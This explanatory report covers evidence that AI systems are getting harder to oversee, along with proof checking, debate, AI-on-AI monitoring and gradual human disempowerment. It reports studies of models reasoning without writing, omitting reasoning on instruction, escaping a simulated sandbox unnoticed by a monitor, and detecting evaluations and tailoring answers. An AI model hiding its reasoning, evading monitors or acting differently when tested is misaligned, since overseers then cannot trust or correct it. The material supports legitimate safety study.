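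The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, had expected oversight to decline. In May, its *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to describe how this might happen. Seven months later, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reported that many of the properties overseers depend on were weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) summarises the results, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives many of the figures.

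Researchers tested how well AI models could solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. They rated each problem by how long a strong competition student would need to solve it. GPT-6 Astra solved problems rated at about 40 minutes, while no model tested earlier had got beyond about 6 minutes.

Another group got a similar result with a wider range of tasks. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the model's time horizon at probably 15 to 40 minutes. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had predicted that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

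AISI also told models to leave certain things out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still had trouble sustaining it over tens of thousands of words. The experiment measured what models can do when instructed, and AISI has no figures on how often they omit things in ordinary use.

A third experiment tested a monitor that had access only to what the model did, not what it wrote. Researchers told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the runs in which it tried. The figure was below 15% for earlier models and 32% for an unnamed newer model.

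The 45% is less alarming than it sounds, partly because it covers only the runs in which Mythos tried to escape. It refused to try in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.36 × 0.45). AISI was also testing a version without the usual safeguards, and the monitor caught almost every escape that required the most complicated actions. The rise since earlier models is more worrying, because it suggests that a monitor that works today may not work on the next model.

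### Why progress makes models harder to read

Models' reasoning seems to be becoming less readable as a side effect of improving the models. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang et al., 2026) looked for the causes by studying two abilities that make a model harder to monitor: reasoning without writing and controlling what it writes. It compared the effects of pre-training, network design, later training by trial and error, and training on text produced by other models.

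Models that were less uncertain about the next word (those with lower perplexity) reasoned better without writing out their steps, and some design changes also helped. Training by trial and error or on model-generated text could make models better at controlling what they wrote. Wang and colleagues admit that these two abilities are imperfect measures of how hard a model is to monitor, but they expect monitoring to get harder as models become more intelligent.

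Lowering perplexity is the main purpose of pre-training, so a company can't easily give it up. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) argues that every leading company should publish how its models' perplexity relates to their unwritten reasoning. According to press reports cited in the paper, Astra also uses a looped design, which runs the same layers several times before producing a word. This lets it do more reasoning steps without writing them down.

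Developers could use extra compute or training to keep a model's reasoning readable. *Monitoring monitorability* found that a smaller model that reasoned at greater length could match a larger one and was easier to monitor, though it used more compute. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards reasoning for being informative about the answer that follows. This made models easier to monitor, including three that the researchers had deliberately made harder to monitor and others they had not altered. The method is promising because it doesn't train a model to satisfy a particular monitor. It is not yet known whether it works on the largest models, or on thoughts that a model doesn't need to write down.

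Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing" (quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*). *An Alien Mind* also has a section on intellect that people don't fully understand. OpenAI still relies heavily on chain-of-thought (CoT) monitoring.

### Checking a result that nobody understands

For some tasks, people can check a machine's answer without knowing how the machine reached it. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers. He had found the proof with Claude. A mathematician who read one line every ten seconds for eight hours a day would need about 16 years to read it.

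Alpöge had written the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Within a day, the people who maintain Lean and its library of mathematics declared full confidence in the proof. KIberblick's *Lean-Community bestätigt den Riemann-Beweis* (2026) points out that nobody had yet understood it.

They relied on four tests that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published nine days earlier, described in Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026):

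1. The statement has to mean what mathematicians mean by it.
2. The code has to compile.
3. The theorem it proves has to be that statement and no other.
4. The proof itself has to be valid.

Dozens of people compiled the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved the right statement. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof. Two of these programs have been proved unable to accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is sound. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that all 175,187 files compiled and that the proof assumes only Lean's three standard axioms.

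The checkers also took precautions against malicious code hidden in the files, so they didn't have to trust Alpöge or Claude. A dishonest AI system could have passed these tests with a false proof only if it had found a flaw in all the checkers.

The checks did not explain why the Riemann hypothesis is true. The Lean community hopes that mathematicians will now work out and explain the new ideas. This became more feasible on 25 November, when a shorter version of 76,000 lines appeared. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with further computer checks. At ten seconds a line, a person could read it in 26 working days.

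All of this depended on stating exactly what to prove. The Riemann hypothesis is that a function called zeta equals zero only at negative even numbers and at complex numbers whose real part is one half. Specialists had already written the hypothesis in Lean, in a project described in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), so Alpöge couldn't adjust the statement to suit his proof.

A small mistake in the statement being proved can make a proof worthless. Suppose someone asks for a program that puts a list of names in alphabetical order, but requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement. They also need to require that the output contain the same names as the input.

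Nobody can write a similar requirement for "safe" or "beneficial", because people disagree about what counts as a benefit and an action's effects may take decades to appear. An AI system could propose a requirement, but a proof checker can't determine whether it captures what people want, so somebody would still have to decide that.

### Learning from superhuman systems

People can learn some machine knowledge that nobody understands at first. AlphaZero, a chess program from Google DeepMind, became far stronger than any human by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched its internal activity for concepts absent from human play. They kept the concepts that another network could learn from examples, then gave four leading grandmasters positions that illustrated them.

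Four chess grandmasters tried to solve some positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. The sample was very small, and practice alone may have helped them, but the experiment suggests that people can learn at least some superhuman knowledge.

Go provides evidence from many more players. In March 2016 the program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one. In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Minkyu Shin and colleagues used another superhuman program to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. They found that the quality of play improved markedly after superhuman programs arrived. Players also made more previously unrecorded moves, and these moves became better, so the players had done more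 than memorise the programs' usual moves.

Go players have not caught up with the programs, however, and most work is less favourable to learning than Go. Professional players benefit from studying the programs because they have to play without help, whereas a programmer can often hand in whatever the machine writes without studying it.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 mostly junior programmers tasks that used an unfamiliar software library. Those who could use an AI assistant finished only slightly sooner than those who couldn't, and they averaged 50% on a quiz immediately afterwards, compared with 67% for the others. People who asked the assistant for explanations did much better than those who left the work to it. The experiment was small and lasted about an hour, so it can't show what happens to experts who review AI-written code for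 years. But AI now writes most of the code at the leading companies, and their staff are under great pressure to work fast.

### Using AI to oversee AI

A researcher who analysed the Hugging Face break-in said that AI agents do too much for people to realistically monitor without using more AI, according to Axios' *AI models are becoming unknowable* (2026).

Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, 100 of which are harmful. A monitor that catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will raise about 10,000 alarms, of which 90 are real. If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the company needs more than a hundred people working full time, so in practice it will use another AI system to sort the alarms.

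This brings back the regress that Gumbau Mezquita described, in which every overseer needs another overseer. Proof checkers avoid it, but only for work with exact requirements. For other work, researchers look for tasks that are easier to judge than to do.

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed using debate to help people check advanced AI. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. In a 2024 experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues, people answered questions about a story they had not read. They were right 60% of the time without help and 88% of the time after following a debate between two models that had read it. But the questions had known answers, and the judges could see which quotations were genuine. Neither would be true in a debate about whether a new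 machine is safe.

An overseer can also find faults in a system that outperforms it at most things. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player, won 14 of 15 games against a program that normally beats professionals. He used a weakness that another AI system had discovered by playing the program over a million times. That system was not good at Go in general, but it had unlimited attempts and a clear score. But nobody could safely let a superintelligence defeat its overseers a million times to learn how it wins.

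Supporters of this approach answer the regress by proposing to build trust in steps. People would thoroughly check one system, use it to help check a slightly stronger one, and so on. This can work, since each step is small and people can stop if the evidence gets worse. But mistakes can accumulate. If each step has a 1% chance of letting through a serious fault that is never caught, the chance of at least one such fault over 26 steps is 23%. Anthropic's 14-day wait would allow 26 generations of models in a year.

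In an August interview for 80,000 Hours, Irving told Tom Reed that he thinks the leading companies have roughly the same plan for superintelligence. They intend to train models to have a good character, use AI to help people supervise them, and do a lot of monitoring. Each part depends on tests to show whether it has worked.

### Models that suspect a test

In 2015 American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed its diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run more cleanly while it lasted. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The official tests were accurate only about how the cars behaved while being tested.

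AI models can develop a similar ability without anyone programming it. In 96% of runs in one AISI test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote down noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. The company says newer models can often detect when they are being tested and may then give the answers evaluators expect, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

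A model may recognise that it could be in a test without behaving differently as a result. To check whether this awareness affected Claude Sonnet 4.5's behaviour, Anthropic suppressed related features inside the model in 2025. The model then behaved somewhat worse in some tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on test awareness. Looking inside a model can therefore be useful long before anyone understands all of it.

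Engineers exposed Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests by measuring what its cars emitted on the road. AI companies can similarly monitor models in ordinary use, or make tests more realistic by basing them on real work. But neither method shows what a model would do with an opportunity it has never had, such as a real chance to escape for good.

Irving (2026), who was AISI's chief scientist until recently, thinks this kind of uncertainty is a reason to pause now. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions Until It's Too Late*, he puts the chance that AI smarter than people will kill everyone at about 50%. The figure, which he doesn't claim is precise, reflects several basic disagreements about AI that he expects to remain unresolved until it is too late to change course.

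Someone who thinks the risk is 5% could accept much of this argument, because it depends more on when the evidence will arrive than on the exact figure. The argument is weaker if researchers learn enough in time from failures like the break-in in July.

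## Whether control could be lost through dependence on machines

People could also lose control if they kept handing decisions to machines until they could no longer manage without them. This could happen even if the machines never deceived anyone or tried to escape.

The best-known version of this argument comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician who killed three people and wounded many others in a seventeen-year bombing campaign. The inventor Ray Kurzweil quoted the passage in a 1999 book and named its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, quoted it again in *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but saw some merit in the reasoning, which has three steps:

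1. Machines make better decisions than people, so people let them make more and more.
2. The decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make.
3. People can't switch the machines off, because they are so dependent that "turning them off would amount to suicide".

The machines would then be in effective control without having seized power or been deliberately given it. Kaczynski also described an alternative in which a small elite keeps control of the machines and no longer needs anyone else.

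### Reliance and dependence

People rely on a machine if they could go back to managing without it, with some difficulty, and depend on it if they couldn't go back. The difference is often whether they can cope without the machine for longer than they would need to replace it. A hospital merely relies on the mains if its generators can run for three days and engineers can restore the mains in one. A city depends on its computers if it has food for three days and people would need three weeks to relearn how to distribute it without computers.

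An institution that relies on a machine can become dependent on it, even without installing any new ones, as the people who remember the old method retire. It could train new people in that method, but it has little reason to pay for this while the machine works. If an emergency later requires the old skills, there may be nobody left to teach them.

Dependence does not always mean loss of control. By common estimates, farmers could feed only about half the world's population without synthetic fertiliser, but people still decide how much fertiliser to make and where to use it. Kaczynski's conclusion holds only if people depend on something that makes decisions and they cannot overrule or replace it.

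### Grids, markets and old code

Electricity grids already fit his first two steps. Supply has to match demand second by second, so automatic equipment makes adjustments that no person could make in time. The third step is more doubtful. In December 2015 hackers cut off about 225,000 customers in Ukraine by opening circuit breakers remotely. Engineers drove to the substations, closed the breakers by hand and restored power within about six hours. This worked because the equipment still had manual controls and the staff knew how to use them. A more modern network might have taken longer to recover.

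People could not take back the work of share trading at its present scale. In 1968 the New York Stock Exchange traded about 13 million shares a day, and for months it closed on Wednesdays so that clerks could catch up with the paperwork. American markets now trade more than ten billion shares a day. But people could trade less. The markets closed for four trading days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the economy survived. Kaczynski assumed that people would have to keep the whole system running, but they can sometimes simplify it instead. Simplifying is much harder with a system that supplies food or medicine.

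The skills needed to maintain software can disappear while the software is still in use. In April 2020 a surge in unemployment claims overwhelmed New Jersey's forty-year-old computer systems, and the governor appealed for volunteers who knew COBOL, a programming language from 1959. The state had let the skill lapse, but retired programmers still had it. If an AI system writes a program that nobody ever studies, no such experts will exist. Another AI system may be able to explain the program, which would help people replace the first system, but they would then rely on the second.

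### How competition drives the handover

Within an economy, Dafoe's competition mechanism may lead people to hand over decisions to machines even if they would all prefer to keep them. Suppose companies that require human approval for important decisions start with half of all business and grow by 7% a year, while the rest let machines decide and grow by 10%. The companies with human approval will have about a third of the business after 25 years and about a fifth after 50, even if no company ever changes its policy.

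The cautious companies in this example still grow almost thirtyfold in 50 years, but they would be in danger if their larger rivals bid up the price of things they needed. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quotes, expected robot industries to bid up the price of matter, energy and space until people could no longer afford to live. He added that governments could prevent this, perhaps for a long while, by taxing the robots' output.

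A law requiring human approval would remove the disadvantage within one country. Companies in other countries could still gain from doing without it, so governments would face similar competitive pressure.

### Joy's proposal and the replies

Joy worried about genetic engineering and nanotechnology as well as robots. All three might produce things that copy themselves, and small groups might be able to use these technologies without rare materials or large factories. He proposed "relinquishment", which meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and not pursuing some kinds of knowledge. His model was the renunciation of biological weapons, though the Soviet Union had secretly violated the treaty banning them. He accepted that relinquishment would require inspections on an unprecedented scale, which would intrude on privacy and trade secrets. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code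 of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report violations.

Relinquishment addresses Joy's fear of self-copying machines better than it addresses Kaczynski's argument about dependence. A research ban can prevent someone from building a dangerous machine, but people could still come to depend on the machines they already have.

Kurzweil replied that giving up whole fields would deny treatments to millions of sick people and drive the research underground. He preferred narrow restrictions and better defences, and pointed out that protection against computer viruses had largely kept up with the viruses. Brown and Duguid (2001), in *Don't Count Society Out*, objected that technological prophets see a technology's path as unavoidable because they look only at the technology and ignore how society redirects it. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recalled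 that futurists in the 1950s had predicted a nuclear power plant in every home.

Society does sometimes reduce its dependence on machines. The US Naval Academy dropped its training in navigation by the stars in the late 1990s, but brought it back in 2015 because an enemy might disable satellite navigation. The home reactor is a less useful example, because Kaczynski was writing about machines that improve on the alternatives, and a home reactor never offered most households anything better than a connection to the grid.

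Adapting to a technology can also mean accepting it. When Joy asked Daniel Hillis about a future in which people merge with robots, Hillis said the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them. This might be true, but getting used to each small change is also how people would come to depend on machines.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could permanently lose their influence even if AI improves in small steps and no AI systems conspire to seize power. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and spread them. If machines can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to look after people.

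The losses could reinforce one another. People who earn less have less political influence, and a government that no longer needs their taxes can more easily ignore them. Machine-made culture could then persuade people that their loss of influence is natural. In the past, a culture that ruined its members also lost their labour, which limited how harmful it could become. That limit would disappear if machines did the work.

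States that rely on oil revenue are a partial precedent. They need less tax from their citizens, and many political scientists think this makes them less accountable. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Institutions can therefore keep serving people even when the state needs those people less, though Norway still needs its citizens as workers and soldiers.

### Owners, voters and loyal machines

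The most detailed criticism is *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research. It grants that people would stop earning wages, but argues that they would still own the companies, chips and land. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners, and if they do, governments can tax them. People would also remain the main buyers of culture, so they could reject whatever harmed them.

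Under this argument, people are protected if they own assets, but the poorer half of US households own only about 2.5% of household wealth. The essay concedes that the likely result is an extreme concentration of power, which resembles Kaczynski's alternative of a small elite. It argues that the elite probably wouldn't lose control too, because a few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies, and their AI systems would warn them if those systems were loyal and truthful. Its guess is that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

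Supporters of the theory reply that even presidents and chief executives mostly serve the institutions they lead. An executive who learns from an honest adviser that automation will eventually make shareholders powerless may still automate, because otherwise the company would lose its market this year. The warning helps only if competitors can agree to act on it. According to the essay, they probably could, because so few leaders are involved and AI systems could help them negotiate and check compliance.

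*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, relies on politics instead. It argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and that taxes on AI might distort the economy less than taxes on people. Voters would have a strong incentive to act if machines were making them poor. But they would need officials who could carry out their decisions, and a government that had lost the necessary skills couldn't quickly regain them after a vote.

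Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly that such scenarios show society sliding towards disaster with hardly any opposition. They include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out protest, conflict and political organisation. He thinks the expectation of superhuman AI could cause great upheaval before such AI exists. The bills and open letters of 2026 partly support him, though resistance can fail, and people often keep using a technology they protest against.

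Handing over decisions might also be good for people. The Alignment Forum essay argues that humans are selfish and often incompetent, so refusing to hand control to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* suggests that people might keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. A patient under anaesthetic, for example, has no control over the surgeon but may still get what they wanted. However, the patient chose the operation, and other doctors can judge the result. A permanent handover would have neither safeguard if people could no longer tell whether the machines were still serving them.

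The essay also suggests dealing with these problems as they appear, since a gradual process gives people time to learn. That is reasonable if the process takes decades, but if an intelligence explosion compressed it into a few years, institutions might lose their expertise before noticing any harm.

### Evidence on delegation and lost skill

Leading AI companies have already delegated a great deal of work to AI. Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's codebase in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). If Claude stopped working and the engineers wrote no more than they do now, they would produce less than a tenth as much code, though they could write more. Such a drop would be a severe setback for the company but not a disaster for anyone else. The figure doesn't measure who decides what to build or whether the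 staff could maintain the code without Claude.

Skills can fade quickly. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics that had begun using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% afterwards when they worked without it. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in the patients or the workload might explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, it appeared within months in doctors who had each done over 2,000 colonoscopies.

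People also follow machines that are wrong. In a 2023 experiment at the Boston Consulting Group, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a problem chosen because GPT-4 tended to get it wrong. Those who used GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to answer correctly than those without it. On tasks that suited the model, its users worked faster and better. Kaczynski's first step is therefore too simple, because people also delegate decisions that machines make badly. Better models make fewer of these mistakes, which gives users less reason to check their answers.

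*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort users' beliefs, values or actions. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand, but they were more common in conversations about personal matters such as relationships. Users gave higher ratings to conversations with more potential for distortion. Companies train and sell assistants partly on what users like, so competition may not favour the loyal advisers that critics of the gradual disempowerment argument are counting on. The paper does not treat deference itself as harmful, since people often have good reasons to take advice.

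The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation leaves people to handle the rare, difficult cases but deprives them of the practice they need to do so. In 2009 ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France jet over the Atlantic and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the plane, and all 228 people on board died. American regulators later urged airlines to have their pilots fly by hand more often. Flying still became much safer as planes became more automated, so losing some skill can be worthwhile if people keep enough for emergencies.

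### The dispute of November 2026

Kaczynski thought nobody would knowingly hand all power to machines, but some people now discuss doing so. On 25 November, Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, described a debate over whether people should willingly give up control. According to Castro (2026), in the Newsweek article *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Mills reported for Axios that some people at Anthropic thought sufficiently advanced AI could eventually take over decisions from humans. Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI publicly opposed such a handover.

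Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, and that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". He accused rival executives of taking "vibes-based" positions, as Mills reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (2026). Constantin reported in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (2026) that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with Amodei. The Straits Times noted that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks on the subject.

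Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He thought letting AI do such tasks was clearly desirable in many cases, according to Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026). He also said it might make sense to slow or stop some uses of AI, to protect jobs and limit how far AI develops more powerful systems by itself.

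This distinction is useful but doesn't answer Kaczynski's argument, which describes people giving up control by handing over many separate tasks. A minister who lets AI draft a budget, forecast its effects and summarise the objections still signs the budget, but may have little basis for changing it. This can happen without any of the executives supporting a handover of control.

### Signs that a handover has become irreversible

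*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost both meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way to get it back. Delegating decisions is not enough by itself, because people may still have the right to decide, other systems to switch to and institutions that can change the arrangement. Governments and companies could test whether these safeguards still work.

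| Test | People can still take control back | They may no longer be able to |
|---|---|---|
| Run a service without AI for a day | Staff keep the essential parts going | Staff can't restore it before supplies run out |
| Replace the AI system | A rival or older system takes over | Every replacement needs the old system's help |
| Overrule a decision | The order takes effect | The order has no effect, or nobody knows enough to give one |
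| Change the law | Machines and their owners comply | AI-run organisations can block or ignore the law |

Counting how often people overrule the machines would not be enough to show whether people are still checking the machines' work. If officials approve 99.9% of an AI system's recommendations, the system may be excellent or the officials may have stopped checking. Inspectors could find out which by planting some bad recommendations. Airports already test staff in a similar way by inserting images of fictitious weapons into X-ray scans to see whether staff notice.

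A single failed test would not prove a handover was permanent, since people might retrain or build a replacement. Repeated failures despite serious efforts to recover would be much stronger evidence, but by then it might be too late to act. Regular drills would give an earlier warning if they showed that people needed longer each time to restore a service, while their ability to cope without it stayed the same.
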